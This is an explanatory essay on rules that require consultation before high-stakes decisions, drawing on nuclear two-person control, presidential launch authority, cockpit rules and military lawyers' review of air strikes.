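# Precedents for Mandatory Consultation Before High-Stakes Decisions

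## What a duty to consult is and the parts it is made of

A duty to consult is a rule that bars someone with the power to decide from acting, or makes the act defective, unless a specified consultation has come first. American nuclear forces apply a strict rule of this kind to the crews who launch missiles but not to the president, who alone can order a launch. In a Minuteman launch control center, an underground post from which Air Force crews control nuclear missiles, two officers check that an incoming order is authentic, take one key each and turn the keys together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes one such post, Delta One, where the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not work both. The launch also needed a "vote" from a second control center or an airborne command post. The president may ask his military leaders for advice, but according to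 the Congressional Research Service, he does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and neither can overrule him.

The two officers who turn the launch keys do not judge whether the launch is wise. They confirm that the order is genuine and then both carry it out, so the two keys guard against a rogue or mistaken officer but not against a mistaken president. Describing such a rule properly requires knowing who must ask whom, about what, and with what effect.

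The phrase "duty to consult" comes from public law. In a 2014 case about a London council's cut to tax relief, the UK Supreme Court held that the same standards of fairness govern a consultation whether a statute or the common law creates the duty. Hospitals, armies and insurers have similarly structured rules under other names. The decider is the person or body with the power to make the decision, and the consultee is whoever the decider must ask.

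A duty to consult exists only where consultation is compulsory. *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (Vermeule, 2011) also covers arrangements that merely permit a second opinion. Under the American pesticide statute, for example, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other federal agencies before registering a product. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, doubt that such clauses lead to much consultation that would not have happened anyway.

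### Six parts

Every duty to consult has a trigger, a consultee, information for the consultee, a time for the consultation, some degree of force given to the answer, and a sanction for failing to consult. A weakness in any one of these can make the duty fail, even if the other five are strong.

The trigger is the condition that makes the duty apply. It can be a clear rule that a clerk can apply, such as an insurer's list of operations, or it can require judgment. The National Environmental Policy Act, the American statute on environmental review, requires a detailed study for major federal actions "significantly affecting" the environment, so somebody has to judge the effects before the duty to study them begins. If the decider makes that judgment, they can avoid the duty by finding that the effects are not significant.

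Rules differ considerably in how carefully they specify who must be consulted. *DAFI91-101* (2020), the U.S. Air Force's instruction on nuclear weapons safety, requires both members of a two-person team to hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, have completed the training, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly.

A consultation can become worthless if the people consulted get too little information. English courts apply four criteria, which go back to a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014), a barristers' note on the Supreme Court case, lists them: the authority must consult while the proposal is still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for an intelligent response, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the results into account. Haringey council did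 not give enough reasons. It asked residents about its preferred cut in relief, of between 18% and 22%, and mentioned no alternatives.

Telling the consultee more is not always better, though. Vermeule points to the risk of an information cascade, in which the person asked second sensibly defers to the first opinion and adds nothing of their own. He sees two ways to avoid this, either sharing all the evidence behind the first opinion or concealing that opinion.

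Advice that arrives after the decider has settled the matter changes nothing, which is why the English criteria require consultation at the formative stage. But consulting takes time, and the situation may worsen meanwhile. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that a president facing an incoming missile attack would have less than ten minutes to decide, and even members of Congress who want a check on first use accept that this would leave no time for consultation. The Air Force instruction allows crews to depart from two-person control when an emergency, which does not include a war exercise, immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon.

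The sanction is what happens if the decider skips the step or does it badly. UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) reports that the judge in the Brent case quashed the decision to close two schools. In the Haringey case, the Supreme Court declared the consultation unlawful but declined to order a new one because that would have been disproportionate, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2014). The difference would matter to a council deciding whether to consult properly. The missile keys need no court to enforce them, because the missile cannot launch without the second officer.

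### Four degrees of force

The remaining part, the force of the answer, comes in four degrees.

Under advisory consultation, the decider must ask for advice but may ignore it. Vermeule finds that American statutes that make one agency consult another usually require little more than this.

Under override with reasons, the decider may reject the advice but must record, and sometimes publish, its reasons. When the EPA writes rules under the pesticide statute, it must ask the secretaries of agriculture and of health for their views. If they answer in writing within thirty days, it must publish their comments and its response with the final rule. Hydropower licensing is stricter, because the licensing commission may reject another federal agency's recommendation only if it publishes a finding that the recommendation conflicts with the law.

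Concurrence means the act cannot go ahead unless the consultee agrees or acts too. The two missile officers need each other's concurrence. So do the two doctors under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, who must both judge a patient terminally ill before the patient can obtain lethal drugs.

A veto is the power to stop an act that the decider wants. Anyone whose agreement the rule requires has a veto and can block the act by staying silent, as when a missile officer prevents a launch by doing nothing. A veto can also be a right to object, in which case silence lets the act go ahead. For example, a bill becomes law if the American president ignores it for ten days while Congress is in session.

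A rule's wording does not fully show how binding it is. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies, whose opinions are formally advisory. Yet an agency that disregards those opinions risks civil and criminal penalties and defeat in court, and Freeman and Rossi conclude that in practice the consultation can work as a veto. The force of the advice and the sanctions for ignoring it therefore have to be assessed together.

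### Four faults, and who could catch them

People defend duties to consult as safeguards against error, ignorance, haste or abuse. A decider in error has the facts and good intentions but draws the wrong conclusion. An ignorant decider lacks some fact or rule that another person knows. A hasty decider acts too soon or in a temporary passion, and one who abuses the power uses it for an end it was not given for. Each of these problems calls for a different consultee.

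The best consultee for reducing error is a competent judge whose mistakes are unlike the decider's. Suppose two people estimate the same quantity, neither tending to guess high or low, and the errors of each have variance σ² (a measure of scatter). If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of the two estimates has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With independent errors (ρ = 0), averaging in the second opinion halves the variance. With ρ = 0.8, as one might fear with two specialists from the same school, it removes only a tenth. Vermeule similarly argues that consulting twelve doctors will not help if their common training contains a common mistake. He also cites a review of laboratory experiments on numerical estimates, which found that three to six opinions typically capture all the gain from adding more. In theory, even a less able consultee can improve the estimate if their errors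 run the other way.

Independence matters much less when consultation is meant to correct ignorance. The consultee must know the missing fact but need not be wiser than the decider. The parents in Brent presumably had no special skill in planning schools, but they knew what closing these two would do to their children. Legal advisers and wildlife biologists are useful in the same way. The US Supreme Court drew the same distinction when it said that the National Environmental Policy Act "merely prohibits uninformed — rather than unwise — agency action".

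Guarding against haste may not require another person. Vermeule retells a Roman story about a woman whom King Philip of Macedon wrongly condemned while drunk. She appealed to Philip sober, and once he was sober he gave a fairer verdict. A compulsory wait rests on the same idea, that decision-makers can consult their later selves. It may also reduce error a little, since experiments find that averaging two guesses by one person beats a single guess, and that the benefit grows when a long interval separates them. It does not help someone who lacks a fact and will still lack it next week. Where delay is dangerous, as with a patient who is getting worse, a compulsory wait can do more harm than a hasty decision.

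Abuse differs from the other problems a duty to consult addresses. Vermeule assumes that decider and consultee want the same thing and differ only in what they know or how well they judge, so his theory does not cover a decider who knows the act is wrong. Advice is no use to such a person. To guard against abuse, the consultee needs separate loyalties and, in most cases, the power to block the decision. Ideally, someone other than the decider chooses the consultee. Weaker duties may still deter some abuse if they leave a public record that someone reads and can act on.

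One arrangement can guard against several faults. The Air Force's stated purpose for two-person control covers both an "incorrect act" and an "unauthorized procedure" by a lone individual, meaning error and abuse. Technical training addresses the first, and the reliability certificate addresses the second. The faults can also occur at different levels of a single system. More launch keys in the silo, for example, would not help prevent an unwise decision to strike first. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, observes that past American reforms aimed to prevent accidents and unauthorized launches, while current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

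### Three questions about evidence

Saying that a duty to consult "works" can mean that deciders consulted as required, that consulting changed their decisions, or that the results were better. Each of these needs different evidence, and people often offer proof of one as proof of another.

An imaginary health plan pays for gallbladder surgery only if the patient has first seen a second surgeon. The plan can tell from its own records whether patients went. To learn whether the visits changed treatment, researchers would have to compare what the first surgeon proposed with what the patient eventually had, and even then some patients would have changed their minds without the visit. To learn whether patients were better off, researchers would have to follow their health for months or years, including the health of those who avoided the operation, and compare it with that of similar patients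 in a plan without the rule.

Attendance, changed decisions and better outcomes do not always go together. A second surgeon who talks people out of operations they needed would score well on attendance and changed decisions, but the patients would be worse off. A review that never alters a decision may be a formality, or the proposals may have been sound to begin with, because a second opinion is worth less the more accurate the first decider is, as Vermeule notes. People may also have withdrawn their weak proposals before review. Freeman and Rossi describe agencies that anticipate one another's decisions and adjust their own without communicating, and a record of objections made and accepted would not show that influence.

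### The seven main precedents

The precedents below differ on almost every part. The entries give the usual form of each rule, and practice varies by country and institution. Cooling-off periods have no outside consultee, so the four degrees of force do not strictly apply to them. The force of the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 American statute on sending troops into combat, changes over time. The president must consult Congress beforehand where possible, and must withdraw the troops after a set period unless Congress authorizes them to stay. A nonconfirmation is a second doctor's finding that a proposed operation is inadvisable. A tumor board is a meeting of specialists who review a cancer patient's case and recommend treatment.

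| Precedent | Trigger | Consultee | Force | Main target fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person control of nuclear weapons | Access to a weapon or critical component; a launch order | A second qualified person; for a launch, also a second crew or command post | Concurrence | Abuse and error |
| Legal advice before a military strike | A planned attack | A military lawyer | Usually advisory | Ignorance of the law |
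| Compulsory second opinion before surgery | A proposed operation on an insurer's list | A second doctor | Usually advisory: the patient may go ahead despite a nonconfirmation | Error |
| Tumor board | A cancer case awaiting a treatment decision | A panel of specialists | Advisory | Error and ignorance |
| Environmental impact assessment | A project or official act likely to have significant environmental effects | Other agencies and the public, on the basis of a written study | Usually override with reasons | Ignorance |
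| Cooling-off period | A purchase or other act that people may regret | The decider, at a later date | Delay, or a right to undo the act | Haste |
| War Powers Resolution | Sending US forces into actual or imminent hostilities | Congress | Advisory at first; concurrence for staying beyond the time limit | Haste and abuse |

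## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

Under two-person control, no one can reach or operate a critical object alone. In *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Pedersen (2017) found the practice on a railway and in bank vaults a century before the Cold War missile crews that people often assume were the first to use it.

In 1855 a British railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks that took different keys. The company kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves with contacts inside the company copied both keys and took the gold. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies that rented out safe-deposit boxes never to keep a key to a rented box, and to open and close the vault only with two people present. The committee was mainly worried about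 lawsuits from customers who claimed that something had gone missing. It also complained that attendants, out of courtesy or laziness, often handled both keys while the customer was out of sight. By 1914 an Illinois company could tell the courts that its boxes opened only when the customer and the company acted together.

Nobody seems to know how, or whether, the practice spread from banks to nuclear weapons. Pedersen found no military document about it from before 1962, and he suggests only as a theory that other industries copied the banks. People guarding something dangerous could easily have come up with it independently. Casinos and drug manufacturers now use versions of it, and the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric identifications.

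### Coded locks

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) is mostly about permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. According to *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a congressional committee had discovered in 1960 that the only protection for American nuclear weapons in Europe against theft or misuse was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. As a remedy, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. He chose the broadest of five options, at a cost of about $23 million, with installation due to finish in August 1964.

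His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four aims that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

- protecting weapons from "an individual psychotic";
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a period of high tension or in combat;
- making weapons useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized them.

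Wiesner thought existing measures already dealt, at least partly, with the lone psychotic. He did not think any available lock could fully protect a seized weapon. He asked what the best existing equipment could do and how fast the government could install it, and did not aim his program at any one of the four.

With a coded lock, the second party is whoever holds the code. Two officers in a launch post serve under the same commander, but Wiesner pointed out that someone at any level of command could hold the code. If a distant headquarters holds it, the unit cannot use its weapon even if every member agrees. If the American officer guarding the weapon holds it, control is the same as it was before the lock. The protection therefore depends on an administrative choice that outsiders cannot see and commanders can reverse in a crisis.

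The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the problem of controlling nuclear weapons "always/never": leaders want the weapons always to launch on a lawful order and never without one, and most measures that help with one of these goals hurt the other. This trade-off is a reason to accept looser controls, and Sokolski and Tertrais report that procedures have tended to favor "always". About half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had old four-digit combination locks in the early 1980s, and until the early 1990s the commanders of American missile submarines could technically launch without any input from outside. The navy instead required many people aboard the submarine to take part. According to Pedersen, a launch required an announcement to the whole crew, two teams of officers to verify the order, and several people to hand over and turn keys.

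### What a launch crew checks

In a Minuteman launch post, two officers separately copy and decode the launch order, then compare results. The launch keys are in a steel safe with two padlocks, and each officer knows the combination to only one. They open the safe, take out the keys and the authentication codes, and check the codes against the message. If everything matches, they enter the code that unlocks the missiles, go to separate switches and turn their keys at the same moment. A second crew elsewhere must then do the same. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) cites the same precaution of two officers turning keys at separate switches for the older Titan II missile.

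*Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that the person giving the order has the legal right to give it, from enabling codes, which unlock the missile or the warhead. Early arrangements could be much cruder. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, General de Gaulle thought his voice was distinctive enough for French commanders to know that an order was his.

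The second officer can therefore confirm that the message is genuine, but it does not include reasons that would let him judge the strike itself. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the legal authority to launch from the physical ability to do so. The two-person rule divides the ability among several people so that weapons are used only as ordered by whoever has the authority, but it does not change who has that authority.

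It matters that the officers decode the message separately. Pedersen describes a computing experiment in which two administrators each had to make the same change to a system before it took effect, instead of one approving the other's work. The researchers asked users to plant back doors, and the system caught all of them because no two users had planted the same one. A countersignature would probably have caught fewer, since a person who sees a colleague's answer tends to defer to it. But the experiment tested people acting alone, so it did not cover two administrators who agreed beforehand, and they would have got through.

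### Where a second person does not help

Any two-person rule can fail if the two people collude or if someone coerces them both. Pedersen begins his history with two robberies in which gangs got past the safeguards by threatening both of the employees whose keys they needed. Organizations screen staff to reduce these risks, and nuclear forces do so heavily. But screening has mostly looked for honesty and stability, and an honest person with a family may be easier to threaten than a dishonest person without one.

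Extra people can also make a system less safe. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when American officials were considering more guards for nuclear sites. Engineers add backups because, if failures are independent, each backup makes it less likely that everything fails together. Sagan argued that human failures are often not independent. Guards share training, information and superiors, so a single cause can defeat all of them, and each new guard might be a traitor. Guards who know that others are watching may watch less carefully, and managers who think a system has become safer may take more risks with it.

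How much of this applies to two-person control depends on whether the rule requires two people to act or only to be present. Launch keys require two people to act. A second officer adds a possible traitor, but a traitor with one key cannot launch anything, so the remaining danger is that each officer relaxes because the other is there. A "no-lone zone", an area around a weapon that nobody may enter alone, requires only that two people be present. Either of them could do harm alone, and the protection depends on the other noticing and stepping in, so Sagan's worry about insiders has more force here. Pedersen cites advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency that the two should swap roles from time to time to avoid becoming complacent.

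The best-known American failure of nuclear custody partly supports the argument. On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, six under each wing, for delivery to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried live nuclear ones. The bomber sat overnight at Minot, flew south the next day and sat for hours more at Barksdale before a crew there noticed the live warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

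The Air Force's investigation found that the crew in the storage building did not inspect the missiles as the rules required, the crew that towed them did not inspect them either, the control center did not consult its records, and the bomber's navigator inspected only the wing carrying the missiles with dummy warheads. In its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put much of the blame on years of declining attention to the nuclear mission. The Air Force had also been storing live and dummy warheads in the same building.

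These look like the failures that Sagan described. Every team wrongly believed that the missiles were harmless, and each seems to have relied on the others to have looked. The strict rules for handling nuclear weapons were not triggered either, because they apply only when people know they are handling one. Minot is good evidence that several checks can be little better than one, but weak evidence that adding checks can lower safety. A base with one check and the same habits might have lost the weapons just as easily, and the episode ended when another crew, at Barksdale, looked at the missiles.

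### Two people in the cockpit

Civil aviation is an unusual case because a regulator encouraged a two-person rule and then backed away from it. In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, a co-pilot at the German airline Germanwings, was alone in the cockpit after the captain went to the toilet. He locked the door and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The captain had an emergency code for the door, but he could not get back in to stop Lubitz. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep out attackers after the hijackings of September 11, 2001, and the new design let a pilot inside disable the keypad for five minutes.

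According to Pedersen, Canada ordered airlines within days to keep two people in the cockpit at all times, and American regulators made airlines' existing practice a requirement. If a pilot stepped out, another qualified crew member had to come in, lock the door and stay until the pilot returned. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended the practice without requiring it, and most European airlines adopted it.

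The European Cockpit Association, which represents 38,000 pilots, objected to the rule requiring two people in the cockpit. It argued that the rule would let in people who could not fly the plane and who might not have passed background checks as strict as those for pilots. EASA then surveyed those affected, and many pilots replied that the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates". In late 2016 the agency proposed that each airline decide for itself whether to keep the rule. It focused instead on pilots' mental health, proposing a psychological assessment before they begin flying for an airline.

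The pilots' objection is close to Sagan's, and it is stronger for a cockpit than for a launch post because one person in a cockpit can do enormous harm alone. A flight attendant may also fail to recognize a wrong input, whereas the Air Force requires both members of a nuclear team to be able to detect a wrong act. However, a flight attendant in the Germanwings cockpit would have needed no flying skills to open the door for the captain. Pilots, whom the rule is meant to guard against, made up 86 percent of the survey's respondents, so a hostile result was likely whatever the rule's merits. The pilots' alternative also has a weakness, because Lufthansa, the parent company of Germanwings, had records showing Lubitz as fully fit to fly.

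Neither side could settle the matter with data. Pedersen cites a count of 416 deaths in deliberate crashes between 1976 and the time of the Germanwings disaster, but these came from a handful of flights in four decades, far too few to compare airlines that had the rule with airlines that did not. EASA was weighing one very rare event against another, and it relied mostly on opinion.

A similar debate has taken place over biological laboratories. A Pentagon task force concluded in 2009 that a two-person rule might help against insider threats, but called it burdensome, costly and physically dangerous for the second person. It favored video monitoring in some of its findings. Federal biosecurity advisers also declined to recommend a general mandate and left the choice to each laboratory.

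### What a clean record proves

As far as the public record shows, no American nuclear weapon has ever been launched without authority. This is limited evidence that the controls work. If the chance of an unauthorized launch had been 5 percent a year since Kennedy's memorandum, there would have been only about a 4 percent chance of getting through the 64 years to 2026 without one. But if the risk had been 1 percent a year, the chance of having no unauthorized launch would have been slightly more than half. A 1 percent annual risk is intolerable for a weapon that could kill a million people, and the record does not rule it out.

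The record also cannot show which safeguard, if any, prevented misuse. Coded locks, personnel screening, the second crew and the officers' own decency all operated over the same decades, and no force ran without them for comparison. Nobody outside the military knows how many people, if any, tried to misuse a weapon. If no one tried, the two-person rule may never have been tested.

Near misses are more informative, although secrecy makes the list incomplete. Sokolski and Tertrais describe a French nuclear device in Algeria that rival factions sought to control during the coup attempt of April 1961. They also describe a 1966 Chinese test, which some observers regarded as unauthorized, that sent a nuclear-armed missile over populated areas. In the United States, the White House discovered in December 1963 that nobody had updated the president's authentication codes for six months. None of these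 incidents led to an unauthorized attack, so a count of such attacks omits them, as it omits Minot. The "always" half of the problem has no record, because no president has ever sent a Minuteman crew a real launch order.

### The president's single voice

None of these safeguards restrains a president who gives the order himself. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the first formal statement of the president's sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, dates the practice to August 10, 1945, when President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit authority. Sole authority therefore began as a check on the generals, and the Council on Foreign Relations still describes it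 as partly a protection against rogue commanders.

Sources disagree about the basis of the president's authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists says that it comes largely from policy tradition, with the constitutional role often cited as the legal basis. A president can change a tradition by directive, and Congress can probably pass a law requiring a second person's involvement, but such a law could fail in court or be ignored if the authority is constitutional. Wellerstein thinks the legal position is less clear than it first appears.

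Wellerstein sets out two main arguments for having a single person decide. A response to a missile attack must be fast, and requiring several people to agree could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might hope to kill one of them or count on their hesitating. The speed argument is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, where the president usually chooses the moment. Some former insiders, including former defense secretary William Perry, reject it even for retaliation because they think the United States could absorb an attack and respond later. On deterrence, Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries see states with collective decisions as less credible, which is somewhat reassuring, although adversaries do not publicize such doubts.

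Lewis and Tertrais report that, among the other nuclear states, Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel expect a more collective decision, even where the prime minister has the legal power to decide alone, while France and Russia are closer to the American model. In Russia, the president, defense minister and chief of the general staff each have a nuclear briefcase, but sources disagree about whether this arrangement checks the president's power. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, some say that all three must agree to a launch, while most informed sources say that any one of the three can order it.

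Defenders of the American system sometimes reply that officers would refuse a mad order. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who indicated that he would want confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime, but they doubt that officers would resist an irrational order during a crisis. Wellerstein also doubts it. He read the testimony at a 2017 Senate hearing as showing that the military thought of refusal narrowly, as a question about the laws of war, and had no formal procedure for a president who insisted. He finds it more useful to worry about a terrible response to a crisis, or about bad judgment encouraged by warlike advisers, than about a president who suddenly goes mad. Requiring the president to consult his advisers would not help if they were the ones encouraging the bad judgment.

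The proposals for reform therefore differ mainly in whom the president must consult. Lewis and Tertrais would have Congress require the president, when time permits, to confer with at least the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, none of whom would have a veto. Steven Andreasen and Anthony Lake, both former White House national security officials, go further in the Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026). They want a law requiring at least consultation with congressional leaders before any first use, with exceptions such as a declared war or a truly imminent nuclear attack. They argue that a president who consults only his own officials may hear only agreement. This seems right, and consulting congressional leaders is the stronger safeguard against abuse or a closed circle of advisers.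 Under either proposal, a president who has made up his mind could still go ahead.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, a bill in Congress, would go beyond requiring advice by forbidding spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared a war that expressly authorized one. Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* quotes the bill's text, which defines a first strike as one made before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies has taken place. Those two officials' judgment of the facts would therefore determine whether the president needs Congress's authorization. The president can dismiss both of them, which weakens the safeguard, though a replacement would still have to vouch for a false report. The bill could also restrict a launch on warning,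 where the case for speed is strongest, because a missile still in flight might not count as an attack that has taken place.

Sole authority seems to have remained the rule in 2025 and 2026, and Andreasen and Lake still described it that way in June 2026. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, with 26 co-sponsors in the House and 7 in the Senate, but it had received no hearing when Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reported on it. Another proposal, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require additional certification before some strikes, according to International Business Times UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*. However, Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that the department is increasing the nuclear options open to the president.

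## Legal advice before a military strike

A military lawyer who advises on an air strike judges whether it is legal, unlike the second officer in a launch post, who can check that an order is genuine but has no part in judging the strike. The lawyer can look at the intelligence, question the analysts and tell the commander that the attack would break the law, but in the American forces the commander can still order it.

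### What the law requires

International law requires states to give military commanders access to legal advisers, but it does not require commanders to consult them before a strike or follow their advice. The requirement is in Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, which requires that advisers be available "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level". The article does not define "necessary" or "appropriate", and it does not mention particular attacks. *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict* (Dinstein, 2021) gives the full wording, which also covers advice on what to teach the troops.

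Even this duty to provide legal advisers was new in 1977. *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978) credits the idea to Canadian experts at preparatory talks between 1971 and 1973, and notes that the 1949 Geneva Conventions had no such provision. Until the Second World War, states had mainly taught their troops the law through manuals, according to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC now regards the duty as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the protocol. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to it, although the United States does not object to this article.

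Any requirement to review a particular strike comes from a country's own orders and doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60, Targeting*, for example, calls it "critical" to include a judge advocate (a uniformed lawyer) in every aspect of developing targets. Each state must also decide whom its lawyers answer to. The ICRC describes two options: the unit commander alone, or both the commander and the defense ministry's legal department.

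### A planned strike

American forces call a strike "deliberate" if they planned it in advance and "dynamic" if the target turned up during operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* introduced these terms in place of "planned" and "immediate".

Planning for a deliberate strike begins with the commander's aim, and only targets that serve it qualify. Huntley (2022) describes the process in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, drawing on experience as a Navy lawyer advising special operations forces between 2006 and 2016. A board of operations officers, planners, intelligence analysts, targeting specialists and lawyers works on targets for weeks or months. Units nominate targets, and the staff check each one against current intelligence, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and two lists. The no-strike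 list holds protected places, such as hospitals and the embassies of countries outside the war, which nobody may attack without national-level approval. The restricted list holds lawful targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on daytime strikes.

The staff then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, using intelligence, past results and computer models. Huntley warns that the estimate leaves out people who wander into the area and explosives stored at the target. If the likely harm is great or the target is politically sensitive, the commander must ask a higher headquarters for permission. Otherwise the commander approves a ranked list of targets, and air planners turn it into flying orders.

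The lawyer has two main questions to answer. The first is whether the target is a military objective, meaning that it contributes to the enemy's military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage. The second is whether the attack would be proportionate, meaning that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The answers can be less obvious than a commander might suppose. According to the Air Force, if an enemy puts an anti-aircraft gun on a hospital, the hospital does not lose its protection because of the gun, but the gun is not immune from attack.

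Much of Huntley's work was asking how old the intelligence was, how reliable its source was and what tied the person or building to the enemy. He asked analysts to explain their reasoning with specific facts, and their explanations either confirmed the case or exposed a gap in it. He also asked whether a different weapon or an extra precaution would do the job with less harm to civilians. These questions require little legal knowledge, and a lawyer who knows the operation well can catch factual errors as well as legal ones. Huntley thinks a lawyer who sits in an office waiting for questions has failed.

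American lawyers do not approve targets, and no strike legally requires their signature. Their advice can be short. *In good faith*, by Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, describes a case in which the words "No legal objection" were enough to let an air strike proceed.

### A fleeting target

Most American strikes in recent wars did not go through that process. In *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*, published in Articles of War, Jones estimates that about 85 percent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State, which began in 2014, were dynamic. A "strike cell" handles these targets from an operations center, day and night. The cell normally includes a lawyer, who asks the same questions as for a planned strike but may have only minutes to do so and may be limited to the intelligence and weapons already at hand.

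Jones describes a special operations headquarters in Baghdad that cleared thousands of strikes. The lawyers, the controllers who direct aircraft and the other specialists each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. Once every paddle showed green, the commander authorized the strike, sometimes within seconds. Formally, the lawyers had no veto, but the local procedure required their approval, which came close to a concurrence requirement. A paddle also conveys doubt poorly, because a lawyer who thinks the intelligence is probably sound but wants ten more minutes to check it still has to show green or red.

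Strikes get even less review when troops call them in to defend themselves. The troops often do not need a formal estimate of civilian harm, although the attack must still be proportionate. The most senior person on the ground may be able to order a strike that would otherwise need a general's approval, and the nearest lawyer is in the operations center that coordinates the aircraft.

Self-defense covers "hostile intent" as well as actual attacks, which gives commanders some choice over which process applies. Huntley recounts an accusation in the New York Times that special operations personnel deliberately described strikes as self-defense to avoid the stricter rules. A former officer told the paper that his task force might count even a car driving miles from friendly troops as a threat. Huntley replies that in his experience a car like that would not be a target without more intelligence,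 such as evidence that it had left a known bomb factory. Both accounts may be accurate for different units. A rule that lets commanders classify their own strikes has the same weakness as an environmental statute that lets an agency judge whether its own project is significant.

### Advice in America, binding rulings in Israel

Israeli military lawyers have much more formal power over planned air strikes. *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023), by the American military lawyer John Merriam, explains that lawyers from the army's International Law Department review every target that planners propose. In wartime, reservists and other specialists join them. They use a checklist to mark each target as approved, conditional or not approved. A conditional target might be a bridge that the air force may bomb only at night, when civilians are not using it. Even an approved target needs a new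 proportionality check before the attack.

Israeli commanders may not attack a target over their lawyers' objection. They can take a disagreement up the chain of command, but the rulings of the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, bind everyone in the army, subject only to the attorney general. An American commander may reject the advice, but one who does so and turns out to be wrong is in a worse position for having been warned.

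The Israeli veto does not cover every strike. Ground divisions hit fleeting targets through "attack cells", small teams that work with considerable independence and had no lawyers when Merriam and a colleague studied them. Lawyers advised the division commander and helped write the cells' rules, and strikes outside those rules went to a more senior officer. An American cell would have had a lawyer in it. Former Israeli military lawyers told the two researchers that planned targets could run out within days, after which almost every strike was on a fleeting one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, claims that Israeli lawyers vet every target except when ground troops under attack need immediate air support. That description is too broad for the practice Merriam saw.

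The two countries also put their lawyers in different places in the chain of command. An American judge advocate usually belongs to the unit that carries out the strikes and reports to its commander. Cohen (2025) argues that lawyers should be able to advise without fearing for their careers, and that commanders generally expect lawyers to find a legal way to do what the commander wants, even if it falls in a gray area. Israeli lawyers report only to other lawyers, which protects them from this pressure. But this independence can also keep lawyers out of meetings where they could have objected to a decision. Merriam and his colleague thought that American commanders were more open with lawyers whom they saw as part of the team, and that Israeli commanders underrated what their lawyers could contribute.

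According to Jadaliyya, the findings on Israeli practice came from two visits, in December 2014 and February 2015, for which the Israeli army arranged access. Merriam said in October 2023 that he had no inside information on how the army was conducting strikes in the new Gaza war. His work is good evidence of how the procedure was designed but weak evidence of how closely the army has followed it since.

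### How lawyers got into the room

In the Second World War, American military lawyers had so little to do with combat that one of them, Colonel Howard Brundage, described his profession as "part of the overhead". In Vietnam, according to Jones, commanders locked lawyers out of the rooms where air controllers chose targets. Some lawyers did advise on naval targets there.

The massacre at My Lai in 1968, in which American troops killed more than 300 civilians, helped change this. An Army investigation found that poor training in the laws of war was one of many causes, and the Pentagon set up a program that gave lawyers a larger role in teaching the troops and writing rules of engagement. Many veterans, however, thought that legal limits had helped lose the Vietnam War. Military lawyers answered that many of those limits had been political, and that the law allowed more than commanders believed.

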